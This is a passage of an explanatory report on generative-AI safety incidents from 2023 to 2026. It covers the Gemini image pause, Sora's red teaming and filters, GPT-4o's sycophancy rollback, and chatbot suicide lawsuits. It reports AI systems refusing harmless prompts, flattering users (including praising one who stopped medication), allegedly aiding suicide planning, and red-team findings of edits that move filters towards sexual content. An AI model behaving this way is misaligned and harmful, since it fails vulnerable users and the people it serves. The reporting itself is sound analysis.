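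The timing and Microsoft's statement leave little doubt that the publicity caused the change. Microsoft had received a warning about the underlying model almost two months earlier. On 1 December 2023 Shane Jones, a senior software engineer at the company, reported that he had found a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards. Microsoft's security team closed the case the same day and suggested that he contact OpenAI. He did, heard nothing, and posted a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, reported by GeekWire, he deleted the post because his manager told him Microsoft's lawyers demanded it.

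Both companies replied that Jones's technique did not get past their safety systems. If they are right, blocking it would not have stopped the Swift images. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, about a different problem. In the letter, which Fortune (2024) quotes, he complained that the tool, by then called Copilot Designer, sometimes added harmful content to a picture when the user had asked for something innocent. A filter that checks only the request cannot catch this. CNBC, which first reported the letter, found days later that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had named.

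The former music-industry executive Neil Turkewitz objected that the January changes protected celebrities but might leave less famous people exposed. Blocking names does have this weakness, because a developer can list a few thousand celebrities but has no list of schoolgirls or former partners. A name is also little use for generating a likeness unless the model has learned the face. Checks for nudity protect private people, as do limits on uploading faces where a tool accepts photographs. Congress and several states later passed or strengthened laws on intimate imagery, but in January 2024 no federal law made it a crime to share such a picture of an adult.

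### Google stops Gemini from drawing people

Capital Brief noted that Jones's letter came only weeks after Google had suspended its own image generator. Google's problem was different. In February 2024, users who asked Gemini, its chatbot, for pictures of historical figures got Black and Asian soldiers in 1940s German uniforms, and American founding fathers of various races.

Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, to avoid the kind of bias that OpenAI had corrected in DALL·E 2. Showing a range of people is sensible for a prompt like "a doctor", where any answer is accurate, but it produces inaccurate images when the request implies who the people were.

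Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Some users had found that it would not draw white people on request. The attempt to avoid offence had therefore led to both needless refusals and inaccurate pictures.

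Testing a few dozen historical prompts before release would have revealed the problem. Google did not publish its tests, but a team that checks whether pictures of doctors are diverse enough will count more diversity as success. It has to think separately of cases where more diversity would be a mistake.

In its announcement, Google gave the inaccurate pictures as the reason for the pause. Conservative commentators and Elon Musk had mocked them for days, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 4% of its market value on the following Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that day that he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks. Google brought it back six months later, at the end of August, with a newer model. It was available first to paying customers, and Google barred photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors.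 These restrictions went well beyond the problem that had led to the pause.

### The election accord

Six days before the Gemini pause, Google and 19 other companies signed an agreement on deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections. About half the world's population lived in countries holding national votes that year. Two recent cases had caused concern. Before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader appeared to discuss buying votes. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The political consultant behind the call said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, fined him $6 million and confirmed that the existing law on automated calls covered AI voices.

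The companies signed the accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI, TikTok, X and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The accord covered convincing fake audio, video and images of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. Signatories promised to assess their models for this risk, to work on provenance, to look for such content on their platforms and to respond to it "appropriately". They did not promise to ban or remove it, and the accord set no penalty. The image generator Midjourney did not sign.

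Developers mostly blocked names and subjects. ChatGPT refused to make pictures of real candidates, and OpenAI counted more than 250,000 such refusals in the month before the American election in November. Meta counted 590,000 over the same period. ElevenLabs stopped users from cloning the voices of leading candidates, Midjourney blocked pictures of Biden and Donald Trump, and Google had Gemini decline most questions about elections. Nobody knows how many requests got through. The refusals show that many people wanted pictures of candidates, though many of them surely wanted them as a joke.

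In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four image generators with 40 election prompts each and got misleading pictures in 41% of the tests. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked pictures of the candidates, but the tools were much worse at blocking prompts for scenes of supposed fraud that named nobody, such as ballots in a rubbish bin. In August, Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image generator that drew candidates with few limits, so people refused by other tools could easily use Grok instead. X, which had signed the accord, offered Grok to its subscribers.

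The accord probably changed little of this. OpenAI had announced its election rules a month earlier and blocked public figures in DALL·E since 2022, and Google had announced its limits on election answers in December 2023. Fear of being blamed for a stolen election explains these measures better than the accord does, and it affected the companies well before they signed in Munich.

### What the counts of election fakes found

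After the elections, several groups counted the fakes:

- The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together.
- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections.
- The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found generative AI in about 6% of roughly 1,000 false claims about the presidential election.

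Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in Wired magazine's database of political AI content. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, they estimated the cost of achieving the same effect without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a clip, and usually found it modest. They concluded that political misinformation depends mainly on people's demand for it.

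All these counts miss fakes that nobody recognised, and they cover private messages and telephone calls poorly. They also cannot separate the effect of the developers' blocks from a lack of interest among propagandists. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates suggest that lack of interest is the better explanation, because someone whose request ChatGPT refused could have made a similar fake by other means. The blocks may still have reduced casual fakes, but the fear in early 2024 was out of proportion to what followed.

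About 20 American states had laws on election deepfakes by the 2024 presidential election. California enacted two of the strictest in September 2024, after Musk shared a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. One law prohibited maliciously distributing deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made the parody, sued the day they were enacted. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both, ruling that the first violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and that the second conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

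Neither law had specified what developers' models must refuse, and a private company may decline to generate images of a candidate, so the rulings did not affect the blocks in ChatGPT and other tools. But they made it harder for a state to intervene if a developer chose not to block such images.

### Sora's ten months

OpenAI showed its first video generator, Sora, on 15 February 2024, the day before the companies signed the election accord. It published sample clips but gave access only to red teamers and selected artists. It released the public version to paying subscribers on 9 December.

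In between, more than 300 artists and other early users from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) also describes outside red teamers in nine countries, who tested successive versions of the product from September into December and produced more than 15,000 generations. Others had tested the bare model early in the year. The red teamers found that certain innocent-seeming settings made the filters more lenient towards sexual content. They also found that a user could move acceptable footage towards something prohibited through several edits, none of which looked serious by itself. In response, OpenAI added safeguards and adjusted its classifiers and lists of blocked words.

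The finished product checked each request several times. A classifier examined the text and any uploaded picture or video, and a tool from Thorn compared uploads with known abuse material. Another program rewrote the prompt to remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects in general terms. While the system generated the video, an adapted GPT model looked for deceptive content. This didn't make the user wait longer, because the check took less time than the video. Finally, classifiers examined one or two frames from each second of the video.

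On a test of nudity and suggestive content, the checks on the request alone stopped 97.25% of disallowed samples, and all the checks together stopped 97.59%. The test had roughly 200 samples, so the later checks caught only about one more. The filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of the prompts it should have blocked, and about one in nine of the prompts it did block was harmless. OpenAI tested this filter on about 500 artificial prompts, which may be easier to recognise than those of a determined propagandist.

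OpenAI limited Sora to adults and let only a small group upload pictures or videos of real people. Nobody could turn a realistic picture of a child into a video. To enforce that rule, OpenAI built a classifier that had to flag realistic children while leaving adults and cartoon children alone. The card gives the counts from a test on almost 5,000 images, and the percentages below follow from them. (In the card, the percentages for the two groups of adults appear to have changed places.)

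| Images | Number tested | Flagged as a realistic child | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

The classifier missed 34 of the 1,589 realistic children. Its main error was to flag almost a third of the drawn or animated ones, which OpenAI's rules allowed. Its precision, the share of flagged images that really were realistic children, was:

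precision = 1,555 ÷ 1,921 = 80.9%

Of the 366 false alarms, 323 involved fictitious children. This would have frustrated children's book illustrators, but the choice is defensible because missing a real child can lead to far worse harm than rejecting a cartoon.

As with the detectors for machine-written text, false alarms would make up a larger share of flags in everyday use, because realistic children would be rarer than in the test set, where they made up about a third. If 10,000 real uploads included 500 realistic children, 8,000 realistic adults, 1,000 fictitious adults and 500 fictitious children, the precision would fall to 57%, and most of the false alarms would be adults. OpenAI acknowledged that such classifiers can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, so these errors might affect some groups more than others, but the card gives no breakdown by race.

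### The testers' protest

On 26 November 2024, two weeks before the launch, a group of artists with early access to Sora put a tool on Hugging Face that let anybody use that access to make videos. In an open letter, they complained that about 300 artists were doing unpaid testing and publicity for a company worth $150 billion, and that they could not share a video without OpenAI's approval. Only a few, chosen by competition, would have their films shown. They felt that OpenAI was using them to make the product look friendly to artists, though they did not object to AI in art. OpenAI shut off all early access after about three hours and said that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use Sora.

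The need for OpenAI's approval also affected the quality of the testing, since it left the artists in a weak position to report embarrassing results. Their feedback did change the product, but partly by reducing its safeguards. Because artists disliked the visible watermark, OpenAI let paying users download videos without it, leaving only the C2PA metadata in the file.

### How much of the delay was for safety

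In October 2024, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said the company had not yet released Sora because it needed to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and find more computing power. There is some evidence for each reason. The early version reportedly took more than ten minutes to make a short clip, and OpenAI eventually released a new, much faster model. So many people tried to join on the first day that OpenAI had to close registration, and Sam Altman said the company had greatly underestimated demand.

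The election probably also delayed Sora's release. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said in March that the company would not release anything unless it was confident about how it might affect elections, and Sora came out five weeks after the American vote. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release it sooner, since Runway, Luma and the Chinese company Kuaishou all released capable video generators that summer, while Sora was still only a demonstration.

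Red teaming of the product began in September, seven months after the preview, so it cannot by itself explain the delay through the spring and summer. The developers presumably spent some of that time building the filters that the red teamers then tested. Even so, a model too slow and expensive to offer to millions of people would not have been released even if it had raised no safety concerns. Safety may well explain the last few months of the wait, but cost and unfinished engineering explain the earlier months at least as well.

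Law had a more visible effect on where Sora was available. OpenAI left out Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area at launch, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Sora* linked this to European privacy and online platform rules that the product still had to meet. Safety concerns showed most clearly in the limit on uploading faces. Early users had told OpenAI they valued the feature, so withholding it from most customers had a commercial cost. OpenAI began with a similar restriction when it released Sora 2 the following year.

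## Flattery, emotional reliance and suicide in chatbot conversations, 2024 to 2025

A chatbot can do harm through hundreds of messages that each follow the rules, whereas a prohibited video usually shows something a classifier can recognise. In 2024 and 2025, people became attached to chatbots, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and two families blamed chatbots for their sons' suicides.

### Why ordinary filters miss these harms

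*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, noted that harm from repeated use may not occur within any one conversation, and that the chat alone may not reveal it. Suppose a lonely user complains to a chatbot every evening about quarrels with friends, and the chatbot sympathises and takes the user's side. A classifier that checks each reply will find nothing to block, but after three months the user may have stopped calling those friends, a change that happens mostly outside the conversation.

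Overly strict filtering is usually only an annoyance, but it can be dangerous when the subject is suicide. A chatbot that refuses every message about suicide turns away people who are asking for help, along with bereaved relatives and students.

Sycophancy comes from training, in which developers reward a model for answers that score well on several measures. One of these may be whether users liked the answer, and people often like agreement. In 2023 Anthropic researchers tested five chatbots and found that all of them were sycophantic, and that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one.

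A simplified calculation shows how the balance can tip. Suppose a training program combines two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = w × quality + (1 − w) × approval

A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on quality (w) | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
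|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

In this example, flattery earns the higher reward once w falls below about 0.56. Training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores best, so a small change in the reward weights can teach it to flatter users even if nobody wants it to.

### The first warnings

OpenAI noticed signs of attachment before most of the public did. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reported that some testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought a human-like voice might strengthen such feelings. It said the examples seemed benign but wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It also thought a chatbot might comfort lonely people but reduce their need for human company. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also lists short-term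 relief from loneliness among the reported benefits.

Two months after the card came out, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to characters that they or other users have created. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after months of using the app. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) reports that the complaint alleged he had become dependent on the characters and that one of them kept bringing up suicide after he first mentioned it. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which she accused of helping to create the product. Google told The New York Times that it had access to Character.AI's underlying models but not to its products or data.

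The complaint objected to the app's design as well as to particular messages. It alleged that the company made characters seem human to keep people using the app, let some characters insist they were real, and offered characters labelled "therapist". It proposed warnings, parental controls and fewer human-like features. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expected difficulties because courts have rarely treated software as a product and are reluctant to blame a film or game for self-harm. He thought the claims about deceptive business practices were more promising.

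Character.AI announced new safeguards as the case became public. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reported better detection of talk about self-harm and tighter controls for minors. The company also added a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that the characters were not people. The announcement did not mention the death, but the company linked to it in a post offering condolences to the family, so the timing was probably not a coincidence.

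In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling meant that a developer could face trial over how it designed a chatbot, though it did not establish that the app had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

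### What the OpenAI and MIT studies found

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. In the first, they ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so no one had to read them. The classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months and received 4,076 replies to a survey.

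Most of these heavy users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Averages can easily hide the top tenth, who triggered them regularly, and the few people who did so in more than half of their conversations.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial, in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each was randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

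People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the links were weak. Time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in human contact, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

The trial cannot show that heavy use caused any of this, because it did not assign participants to heavy or light use. Participants with less human contact at the start tended to use the chatbot more. A divorce, for example, might well make someone lonelier and also lead them to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could have come from the holidays or the season.

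The study did assign voices and conversation topics at random, so its evidence about their effects is stronger. For the same amount of use, people given either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people given text, contrary to the worry that a human-like voice would increase attachment. However, people given a voice spent longer with the chatbot, 6.16 minutes a day for the expressive voice against 4.35 for text, so adjusting for time may remove part of the voice's effect. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, the advantage of the voices shrank or disappeared.

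Participants averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, or about teenagers. OpenAI staff helped run both studies, though the researchers registered the trial's main questions in advance and published results that were awkward for the company.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

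A month later OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so plainly that they began posting examples online. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT congratulated a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It presented this as an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

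| Check before release | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users, with no measure of sycophancy |
| Conversations with in-house experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

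OpenAI had not asked the experts to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. It relied on the favourable numbers rather than the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked. A model that flattered people successfully would do well at both stages. OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

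OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring led to the withdrawal before any regulator had time to act. The company then changed its release rules so that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the user trial looked good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try models early and explain smaller updates publicly. These rules address the actual mistake, but they still depend on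 managers being willing to delay a model that users like.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, compares it with the distress of people who used the companion app Replika after its maker cut back romantic conversations. People often experienced such changes as bereavement. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, and one user told TechRadar, in *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life*, that it felt like a broken promise. A developer that makes a chatbot less intimate may therefore lose customers and hurt the people who depend on it most.

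### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company.

The parents alleged that their son, Adam, began using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as a confidant. According to the complaint, it drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and helped him plan his death. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, but the company never stopped the conversations. The parents pointed out that OpenAI did block requests for copyrighted material. Their lawyers also argued that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged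 their son to kill himself*); the tests for GPT-4o had lasted a single week.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. That number is hard to interpret on its own because it would include any message urging Adam to seek help.

In its court response in November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, whose terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company claimed that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get round its warnings, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also said the complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as it was built to be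 used.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in the same conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in general terms on the day of the lawsuit, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) summarised the problem: the safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. Microsoft had met a similar problem with Bing in 2023 and had capped the length of conversations. OpenAI did not impose a cap, which would have made ChatGPT less useful for long pieces of work.

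### An independent test of answers about suicide

The same day, the journal Psychiatric Services published a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answered questions about suicide. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, conducted the study with funding from the US National Institute of Mental Health (Fortune, 2025).

Thirteen clinicians first rated 30 questions by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then put each question to each chatbot 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or deflected in each of the 9,000 responses.

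The chatbots did well at the extremes. None of them directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones, such as requests for statistics. Their answers to the questions in between did not follow the clinicians' ratings. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the questions in the second-highest category, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was more cautious, but it also often declined harmless factual questions.

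Asking each question repeatedly is a strength of the study, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. But the researchers scored whether an answer was direct, not whether it would have helped. They also asked single questions rather than holding longer conversations, so the test covers the conditions in which OpenAI considered its safeguards most reliable. Ryan McBain, who led the study, wanted developers to agree on guardrails and common standards for such answers.

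### Meta's rules and the trade commission's questions

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules drew anger because they permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

More red teaming would not have solved this, because testers who compared a chatbot's replies with those rules would have marked a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable. A block rate has the same limitation, because it counts only what the developer disallows.

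Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, calling them mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and 44 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding that they protect children. At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and was limiting which characters teenagers could use. The Reuters report almost certainly caused Meta to remove the passages, and the outcry that followed best explains the new restrictions for teenagers.

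On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children before and after release, how they enforced age limits, how they approved characters and how they made money from the time people spent chatting.

The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The orders required the companies to answer in writing, but not to change their products. A company that had never tested for emotional harm would have to tell the commission so.

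### Parental controls and new tests at OpenAI

A week after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to add parental controls within a month. It also began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which it said followed safety rules more consistently.

OpenAI released the parental controls at the end of September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and turn off memory or voice. OpenAI could also alert them if its systems and reviewers detected signs that the teenager might be in danger. But the controls only worked if the parents knew about the chatbot and the teenager agreed to link accounts. The teenager could later undo the link, though the parent would be notified.

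On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what percentages of users showed signs of crisis in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society cited at the time. The last two columns compare the updated GPT-5 of 3 October with earlier models.

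| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People | Acceptable answers in automatic tests, August and October | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as graded by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% and 97% | 42% |

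The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. As with the detectors for machine-written text, even a low error rate can produce many false positives. Wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 as suicidal would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. OpenAI's system may also miss people who only hint at their feelings. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. But the quality of ChatGPT's answers matters a great deal at this scale, because if it handled 99% of those 1.2 million people well, it would still fail 12,000 of them every week.

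### How far to trust the scores

Each automatic test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and another language model graded the answers. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores are not representative of everyday use. This also makes the improvement look larger, because a new model tends to do better on examples chosen because an old one failed them.

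Psychiatrists and psychologists also graded more than 1,800 answers as desirable or undesirable, and found smaller improvements. Judging by the automatic test, failures on psychosis and mania fell by almost nine-tenths between August and October, while the clinicians found that the newer model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different older models and different questions, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the automatic score alone.

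Two clinicians looking at the same answer agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. A common measure of reliability, Cohen's kappa, corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement rate of 74% can be moderate or poor, depending on how often clinicians call an answer undesirable. If they call half of all answers undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48, a moderate result. If they call only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa drops to 0.19, which is poor. OpenAI's post does not give the share called undesirable. The clinicians also belonged to a network that OpenAI set up, and some of its members had helped write the model's ideal answers. Their grades are useful evidence that the model improved, but an outside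 group should repeat the grading.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard tests for future models, which already covered self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the first scores. The company had described emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024, more than 14 months before it added the test. In May 2025, it admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

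OpenAI wrote a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. In 2026 it gave the model short safety summaries to help it recognise risks that only become clear over time. It reported a 39% improvement on suicide and self-harm cases with GPT-5.5 Instant.

The lawsuit probably hastened OpenAI's work on better tests for emotional distress rather than causing it, since the company had announced that work in GPT-5's system card before the Raines sued. The suit better explains the parental controls, which OpenAI announced within days of the filing. On the day of the filing, the company wrote that recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak sooner than planned. OpenAI said the work was already under way, which may be true, but by then ChatGPT had been open to teenagers for almost three years without such controls.

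### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the company would limit teenagers' chat time until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

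SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users, or 2 million people. It also quoted the company's explanation, which cited news reports, questions from regulators and concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company thus conceded that filtering messages was not enough, a year after it had responded to Garcia's suit mainly with better filters and notices.

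There is unusually good evidence that outside pressure caused Character.AI to ban teenagers from talking to its chatbots. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, noted that several families had already sued. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had proposed a federal ban for minors the day before the announcement. The company named regulators among its reasons, and it had no ordinary commercial reason to give up a tenth of its users. It may have wanted to avoid paying further damages, but that motive also came from the lawsuits.

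Character.AI's ban works only if the company can tell which users are under 18. It planned to estimate age from behaviour and ask for further proof in doubtful cases. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about that process, although child-safety campaigners praised the decision. A teenager who passed as an adult would get the adult version, and those who were blocked could move to an app with weaker safeguards.

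In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers who had become attached to a character might be at risk of self-harm when they lost it under Character.AI's ban. She asked the state to alert parents. Character.AI replied that it had consulted experts in teenage safety, reduced chat time gradually and given users lists of mental health services.

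## Real people's likenesses and the labelling of AI video, 2025 to 2026

Chatbot developers tightened their rules for teenagers in the second half of 2025, but OpenAI had loosened its rules on pictures of real people that spring. On 25 March it gave ChatGPT a new image generator that would draw adult public figures on request. OpenAI had tried to stop its earlier DALL·E models from producing any image of a public figure.

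### OpenAI's looser rules for pictures

OpenAI's new image generator was part of GPT-4o rather than a separate diffusion model, and it followed detailed instructions better. It could alter uploaded photographs, and some of its pictures could pass for photographs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledged that, without safeguards, people could use it to alter photographs in ways that harmed the person shown. OpenAI tried to block sexual images, realistic pictures of public figures under 18, and edits to photographs of children. It also refused requests to imitate the styles of living artists. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

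Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, or which people are important enough to protect. She also argued that broad refusals could cause offence. The model had previously refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied something was wrong with being either. Jang thought developers easily fixate on possible disasters and undervalue the everyday enjoyment that a ban takes away.

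Her argument is convincing for satire and teaching, where a ban on politicians' faces blocks a lot of harmless work. It is less convincing on the opt-out, which requires the people depicted to act first. They have to know the list exists, and many will learn of it only after seeing a picture they dislike.

Public pressure for caution cannot explain why OpenAI loosened its rules on image generation. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have been keeping pace with competitors such as xAI, which restricted image generation less. Jang did not mention competitors, but the release was a commercial success. Altman said on 31 March that a million people had signed up within an hour, although the main attraction was turning family photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

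### Veo 3 adds sound

Google released Veo 3 on 20 May 2025. Most earlier video generators had produced silent clips, but Veo 3 generated speech and background noise along with the picture, so users could make videos of fake witnesses or newsreaders speaking.

Google's technical report *Veo* says that Veo 3 could turn a still picture into "quite good" deepfakes, meaning fake footage of real people. Google considered the risk limited because specialised deepfake tools did better and gave more control over speech. Veo 3 also tended towards dramatic camera angles and made small errors that showed its clips were fake. But the comparison with the best specialised tool leaves out how many more people would use a simple one from Google.

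Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes tests by a group outside the development team, red teaming by internal and external specialists, and a final review by a Google DeepMind council. The card does not give a block rate. Google reported that its safeguards reduced violations and that it fixed specific problems before launch, but outsiders cannot tell from this how many remained.

In June 2025, Time magazine published clips it had made with Veo 3, including a crowd burning a temple and an election worker shredding ballots. The clips could mislead people without showing anyone famous, so a filter for likenesses would not have helped. After Time contacted Google, the company said it would add a visible watermark to Veo 3's videos, which until then had carried only a hidden one. The timing suggests that press attention at least hastened the change.

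### How Sora 2 handled real people

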